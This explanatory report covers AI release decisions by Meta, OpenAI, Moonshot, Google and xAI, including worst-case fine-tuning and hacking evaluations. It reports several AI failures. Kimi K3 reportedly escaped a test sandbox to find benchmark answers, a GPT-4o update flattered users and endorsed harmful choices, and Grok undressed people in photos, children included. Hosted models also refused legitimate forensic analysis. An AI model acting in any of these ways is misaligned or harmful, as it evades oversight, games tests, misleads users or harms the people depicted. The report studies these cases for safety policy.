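By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and companies such as AT&T and Goldman Sachs were using them without paying Meta. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. The download figure overstates the number of users, since one organisation may fetch the same files many times. It also doesn't measure how much better off those users were than they would have been with a hosted service. The difference was probably large for some users, such as a hospital that may not send patients' records to an outside company but can run an open model on its own computers.

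Harms from the leak are harder to find. After it, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks". By June 2023 the senators could cite someone who had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers took offline soon after launch because it gave false and troubling answers. But Stanford had received LLaMA with Meta's approval, so Alpaca was not a result of the leak.

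The most serious report came in November 2024, when Reuters found that researchers linked to China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. It is unclear how much Llama helped them, and they could have used another model.

This list would be short even if misuse were common, because when an open model writes a fraudulent message, neither the developer nor the victim usually learns which model wrote it. Its shortness is still evidence against the most alarming predictions, since an attack that caused a disaster would have drawn investigators. The evidence on the Llama models of 2023 and 2024 is therefore compatible with a large benefit and a modest harm, which would make open release a reasonable choice whatever Meta's motives were.

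### From open Llama to closed Muse

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when it would withhold a model because of the risk of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks or from chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards such a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" such a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk enough. A model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model would do as well, so Meta's strictest rule depended partly on what other developers had already released.

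Two months later Meta released Llama 4, again with open weights. It was a disappointment, and critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the answers to benchmark tests. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

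In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

The change came on 8 April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's team. Meta used it to power its own chatbot and did not publish the weights. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been pleased with the model rather than the decision to close it. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its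 first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open weights, most commercial use allowed |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | Open weights |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open weights |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed, with paid access |
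| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open weights, limited commercial terms |

Meta moved back towards openness that August. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release, *The Future is for Everyone*, which Nolan (2026) described in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. In it, he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should hold it.

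His company was more selective in practice. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open the weights. In mid-October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, but kept its newer and stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed.

### Safety, rivals or copying

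Some direct evidence supports the safety explanation. Zuckerberg cited safety as a reason for care in July 2025, just over eight months before Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Two days before the launch, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually but first wanted to make sure that they did not add new levels of risk. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open version received extra safety training and met the release thresholds in a newer company framework. By this account, Meta's six closed months in 2026 were a staged release.

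The same Axios report, however, gave a second reason, that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary. If a later and presumably stronger version was safe enough to publish in October, the first Muse Spark could probably have been made safe enough too. Meta may not have known that in April, but the 2025 letter did not describe any particular danger. TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* remarked that the letter mentioned safety only once, and briefly, amid sweeping talk of progress.

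TechRepublic is also the main evidence for the second explanation, that Meta grew tired of being copied. It says open release backfired financially when the Chinese company DeepSeek built more advanced and cheaper models on Llama. This is only partly right. DeepSeek published retrained versions of Llama in January 2025, but the models that made it famous were its own designs. The timing doesn't fit well either, since Meta published Llama 4 three months after DeepSeek's success. In August 2026 Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as a reason to publish more. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he asked for lower US barriers so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones. Fear of copying may have influenced what Meta withheld, but it cannot explain why Meta resumed publishing when the threat of copying was at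 least as great.

Meta's competitive position explains more of the sequence. In 2023 it was well behind in chatbots and had no models to sell, so giving Llama away cost it little and hurt companies that did sell them. By April 2026 it had spent billions on a new laboratory and had a model that, in its own tests, beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's on at least two benchmarks. It kept that model closed, and by July it was charging for access. In August, while its models still trailed the leaders, it began releasing some openly again. Nolan saw this as a possible attempt to regain momentum and stand out from closed rivals. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* added that running AI models had become expensive and that businesses now wanted more control over the models they used.

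In July 2024 Meta published its largest Llama model even though it matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. This is one clear exception to the simple rule that Meta opens its models when it is behind. The difference by 2026 was that customers were paying for Meta's best models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue was no longer true of them.

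### Did openness follow the risk?

A company that completely ignored outsiders could have made the same choices. Suppose such a company gains 30 from opening a model, through hiring, standards and weaker rivals. In 2024 it sells no access, so it loses no sales by opening its models and publishes them all. In 2026 it would lose 60 in sales by opening its best model and 10 by opening an older one. It therefore publishes the older model and keeps the best one closed, as Meta did in October.

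A developer that cared only about risk would also have kept its most capable model closed in 2026, so Meta's latest decisions don't show whether it was acting on risk or on other incentives. Its earlier decisions are more informative. Between February 2023 and July 2024, Meta loosened its terms as its models became much more capable, the opposite of what we would expect if its caution rose with capability. It applied its strictest conditions to the weakest model in the series, just after the Galactica scandal, and dropped them once it saw how many people wanted the product.

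Meta's openness may still have been right for the time. If every model of that period was too weak to do serious harm, as Manning believed of LLaMA, a careful developer could have released them all openly, and the mistake was restricting access to LLaMA in February 2023. But Meta had not shown that the models were too weak to do serious harm when it made its decisions. It published little about LLaMA's risks and almost no detail about the weapons tests on Llama 2. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, accepted open models in principle but told Goldman that he did not think it was appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

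Wang cited both security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Meta's later decisions may show which mattered more. If Meta openly releases Muse Wonder once a better model is on sale, with no new evidence about Muse Wonder's dangers, commercial interest will be the more likely reason for the delay. If Meta keeps it closed after it has stopped earning much, and gives test results as the reason, that would be the first restriction in the series to disadvantage the company without an obvious commercial return.

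## OpenAI's delayed open-weight model and its Chinese rivals

In the summer of 2025, while Mark Zuckerberg was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, OpenAI prepared to release a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice, citing safety the second time. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible and tested how dangerous it became. Chinese developers released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

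### From promise to release

OpenAI began to reconsider its policy around the time DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights on the day it announced the model, under a licence that allows almost any use. Asked about publishing weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" but that a new strategy was not its highest priority, in remarks Willison reprinted.

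On 31 March, Altman promised an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA. OpenAI planned to release it in June, but Altman then asked for more time because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 12 July, he postponed the launch again, a week before it was due. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he did not know how long that would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research executive, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

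OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The larger of its two versions runs on a single high-end chip.

### Training the model to do its worst

Earlier tests of open-weight models, such as Meta's tests of Llama 2, had mostly measured how often a model refused harmful requests, a behavior that an attacker can train away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out what a capable attacker could achieve. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI then trained hostile versions of the larger gpt-oss model but did not release them.

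For biology, OpenAI produced a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, gave it a web browser and trained it on biological problems. On four tests, this version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

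For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system, then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks. The extra training improved the puzzle scores so little that chance could explain the difference, and no version did better than o3. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack on any of the networks. The hostile model often mismanaged its time or abandoned promising approaches, and more hacking practice did little to fix this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

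OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The hostile version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, mostly by small margins. In the SecureBio tests it scored three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not trained the other models to be harmful, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not advance the frontier much.

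OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but this precaution seems to have achieved little. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that reduction.

### A threshold that outsiders could not check

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, defines a "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both biology and hacking, so if gpt-oss scored lower than o3, OpenAI could treat that as a sign that gpt-oss was also below "High".

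The margin may have been narrow. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The verdict on gpt-oss therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. At METR's urging, OpenAI checked ProtocolQA again, found that an earlier version had overstated models' performance, and reran all the models on a corrected version.

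METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI first answered that it made a "holistic" judgement. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss ranked against other models but not whether any result would have stopped the release.

The review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent.

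In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against a changing standard, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They counted hundreds of versions that users had since published without the safeguards. Those versions confirm OpenAI's reason for testing a hostile version, but the count doesn't show that anyone used any of them to do serious harm.

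### What three weeks cost OpenAI

OpenAI gave up very little by waiting. Its income came from ChatGPT and paid access to hosted models, and Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company kept its most valuable technology closed. Gpt-oss matched o4-mini on general tests of science and mathematics, so customers who could run it on their own machines had less reason to pay for o4-mini. The delay may therefore have protected some revenue.

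The delay gave competitors more time to win over developers who wanted open weights. Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 the same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI kept testing anyway, which counts slightly in its favour, but K2 was no threat to its main business. In June, OpenAI had also been willing to wait weeks for a technical improvement, so the July delay doesn't show that it gave safety special priority.

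Fear for its reputation could also explain a short delay. Unlike Meta, which withdrew Galactica after three days of criticism, OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss once it was released. The tests are better evidence than the delay that OpenAI was concerned for others, because a company worried only about embarrassment could have stopped at measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI also paid to study what an expert attacker might do with the model, and it published the finding that the model might add to biological risk. It could still benefit commercially if regulators adopted such tests as a standard, since smaller competitors would find them expensive.

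### DeepSeek, Moonshot and an eleven-day interval

DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model, so outsiders had no time to test R1 before the release became irreversible. OpenAI's study later provided some evidence about an updated R1 but did not measure what the model could do after hostile training. Özcan and colleagues reported that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The researchers acknowledged that both companies might have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' judgment.

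Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, and with leading closed US models.

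| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

A human expert would need about 20 hours to attack the simulated network. It had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. K3's single success therefore suggests that it could attack small, weakly protected companies once it had a way in, but is little evidence that it could attack well-defended ones.

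K3 was well behind the frontier, which was a reason to think publishing it would be tolerable. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, whereas the public uses those models with safeguards on. An unskilled attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model.

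Moonshot published the weights on the date it had already announced, so nothing indicates that the results affected its decision. Its technical report came out after the two institutes' findings, according to TechInformed. Several outlets reported that K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Why openness pays in Beijing

Moonshot could publish K3's weights and still expect to sell access to the model. Few customers own the 64 or more chips Moonshot recommends for running it, so most will pay someone to host it. Moonshot was the only host for the first eleven days. It then attached a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called restrictive. Like Meta's terms for Llama 2, the licence suggests that Moonshot wanted wide adoption while keeping some commercial control.

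The Chinese government also wants its companies' models to spread. Commey treats R1 and K3 as examples of a policy set out in a 2025 national plan, which calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government promoted the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Chinese rules require providers of public AI services to complete security assessments, but don't give the authorities a way to recall weights downloaded abroad.

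The US government also encourages open models. Its voluntary safety review of new models apparently exempts those with open weights, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whichever company made it.

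### Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability

Moonshot was more open about risk with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it began hosting on 23 October 2026. The model was a further-trained version of K3 and was much closer to the frontier. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading closed models.

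During training, Moonshot found that its model was getting steadily better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises later in training, and removed both for the open release. Moonshot then tested how well models could write working attacks for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

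The original K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the removal, K3.1 Pro's hacking score would have been about 57 points higher than K3's, and the removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points. This was still enough to move K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7%, to slightly below it.

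Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers provide, but it gave up little of commercial value, because it kept the general programming skills that customers pay for. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

Moonshot also had a political reason to be careful. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November.

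### When a substitute already exists

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models that attackers could already download, and Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by pointing to closed models that had been public for at least three months. According to this argument, a release causes harm only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than they already could. If a close substitute exists, the release adds little harm, while users still gain privacy, lower prices and freedom from a single supplier.

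Open-weight models can also help defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

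The argument is weaker when the substitute is a closed model. OpenAI's biology study used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what attackers might extract from a hosted system. Most people who want to misuse o3 would get less help from the hosted version, and OpenAI could close their accounts. A downloadable model of equal ability would therefore give them something they could not get from o3.

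Even when the substitute is open, letting every developer use the argument creates a problem. Suppose two companies hold equivalent models, and publishing either one would cause harm of 100. If both publish, each can truthfully say that the harm would have been 100 without its own release, so each company's additional harm is zero even though the total is 100. Making developers pay for all the harm they add would not solve this, because neither would owe anything.

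The shared level of risk can also rise in steps. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 30 on a scale where 60 means that novices can do severe harm, and every developer is willing to exceed the current highest score by 5. After six such releases, the highest score is 60, yet no developer has broken its own rule. The same thing could have happened with the successive versions of GPT-2, but one company made all those decisions and could have stopped. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the amount each release adds. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier sets no absolute limit, because the frontier moves whenever anyone releases a better closed model.

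Open models became much better at hacking between the gpt-oss and K3 releases. In OpenAI's 2025 study, no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. About a year later, K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure the rate of progress. But on Moonshot's own test, its open models went from solving a third of the tasks to four fifths in a little over three months.

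The potential harm is greatest in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from 2025, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. This estimate is very uncertain. The essay assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would imply 30,000 deaths a year, and it would take an increase of about 0.33 points to reach 100,000.

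The essay still concludes that publishing these models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to control much more powerful AI. But it calls such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial body makes the decision, because a company would be imposing the risk on people who had no say.

A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would stop the gradual rise, but a developer that adopted one alone would lose users to competitors and protect few people. MacCarthy argues the US government could enforce a limit through the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, though it could not easily reach facilities abroad. Reaching them would require cooperation with China, whose draft export controls suggest it already sees some danger in letting AI hacking tools spread.

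## Products released quickly despite internal warnings or missing safety reports

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss partly because it could never recall the weights after release. Mistakes in a hosted model are easier to correct, and some companies have released such models sooner than their own staff wanted or before fulfilling their public promises. The best-documented examples are two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the image editor in xAI's chatbot, Grok.

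### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then wrote a testing procedure for catastrophic risks. The first big chance to apply it came with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers completed the work in a single week despite complaints from employees.

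A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because it made a bad result much easier to act on, but it also means that OpenAI intended to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found. The advisers who were supposed to review the results knew in advance that they would have little time to do so.

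The tests mattered even though employees expected the model to pass. Suppose there was a 5% chance that GPT-4o had a dangerous ability, which unhurried testing would find 90% of the time and hurried testing 60%. After a clean result, the chance that the model had the ability would be 0.5% if testing was unhurried and 2.1% if it was hurried. Outsiders don't know how much accuracy, if any, OpenAI lost by hurrying.

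According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 people outside OpenAI tested successive versions of the model from early March until late June, so some of the testing took place after the launch. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, which may explain why the testing continued.

OpenAI kept to its schedule by rushing its tests for catastrophic misuse, and no such catastrophe followed. The rush mostly damaged trust inside the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. OpenAI denied cutting corners but promised to allow more time in future.

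### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was much more sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

Like Meta with Llama 2, OpenAI trains its models partly to write answers that do well on a combination of scores. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

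For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.6 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.62. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its changed tone, though none named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the new version on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers'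 concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also trained the model to win. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. Only the staff reviewers judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch, since it had evidence that customers preferred the new version. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as reprinted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of the harm, including reports that ChatGPT praised a decision to stop taking medication and supported delusions. It is unknown how many people acted on such answers, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy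 in GPT-4o*, so even a very rare effect could have reached thousands.

The company corrected the fault quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. Keeping that promise would sometimes mean withholding an update that customers like, which is a bigger sacrifice than withdrawing one that had become an embarrassment.

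### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare this with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish a report, including safety test results, on every major release more powerful than existing models. In October 2023, Google accepted a similar code of conduct drawn up by the G7 countries. It then signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) along with 15 other organisations, including OpenAI and xAI.

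The signatories in Seoul promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. The text sets no deadline for the public report, and it allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. Google could therefore argue that a late report still met the commitment, and it told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Allowing late reports makes the promise much less useful, because people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it.

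On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a different defence. She said the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results after improving the model with users' feedback. But according to TIME, Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". Google had also labelled Bard "experimental" two years before.

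Google then published the report in stages. It released a short model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the whole model series became generally available. It added 17 pages on specific tests on 28 April and published a longer report in June.

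That longer report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alarm threshold for help with hacking, a result that outsiders would have wanted early. Google sets its alarm thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it can make high-impact attacks about ten times cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach that level, but it solved six of the 12 hardest challenges in a test of hacking skills, where one success in 10 to 50 attempts counted as a solution. Google thought a model released within the next few months might reach the critical level, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on protections. The report covers versions up to June, so readers can't tell from it how much of this Google knew in March.

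In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed when the public can use it, publish safety results on a fixed timetable and name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

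### A missing report and a missing test

While Google's model card was missing, Transformer pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or only the report. The difference matters because a company that skips a test doesn't know whether its model has the fault the test would have found, while a company that only skips the report may know but leave everyone else uninformed.

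The later documents suggest that Google's main failure was in reporting its tests. Google says it tested the model internally before release, and the results were mostly reassuring. Haste therefore explains the delay better than a wish to hide bad news, though the hacking result would have been awkward in a launch announcement. However, the UK institute's test, an important one, came after the release and so could not influence it.

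OpenAI ran many tests on the update that made its model flatter users, but none for flattery. A published report could have listed only the tests it ran, but if OpenAI had released that list before the launch, someone outside the company might have asked why none of them covered flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

| Release | Tests before release | Safety report |
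|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk in one week, outside testing from March | After launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Internal tests, according to Google | Short card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | General tests and a user trial, none for flattery | Explanation after the withdrawal |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Internal tests, according to xAI, with no details | None at launch |

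xAI's launch of its Grok 4 model, which Nolan (2025) described, left outsiders with the least to go on. But late or thin reports were common that year. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, 22 days after releasing the tool. It said it would publish none for GPT-4.1, on the ground that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 almost as thin as Google's first card.

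Writing up finished tests costs very little compared with training a model, so when companies publish late, it is probably because they won't delay a launch to finish the report and face almost no consequences for being late. The press and lawmakers criticized Google, but the pledges carried no penalty. Customers could also easily ignore the pledges, because they can try a model immediately and have little use for a table of hacking scores. Those scores would be more useful to the people an attacker might harm, but those people aren't buying anything from Google.

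### Grok's image editor

In December 2025 xAI added image-editing tools to X, the social network it owns. Anyone with an account could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result would appear publicly. Late that month users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Staff also knew that X's filters were a poor defence, because the filters usually found images of child abuse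 by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include a newly edited picture.

Few people at xAI were in a position to stop the launch. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three members, while competitors had dozens. Gold also reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had recently told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three senior safety staff announced their departures around that time. Former employees described a similar situation to The Verge. According to The Decoder, one of them said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

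On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from an overlapping 11-day period. It classed about 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group scaled these results up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, and so estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children.

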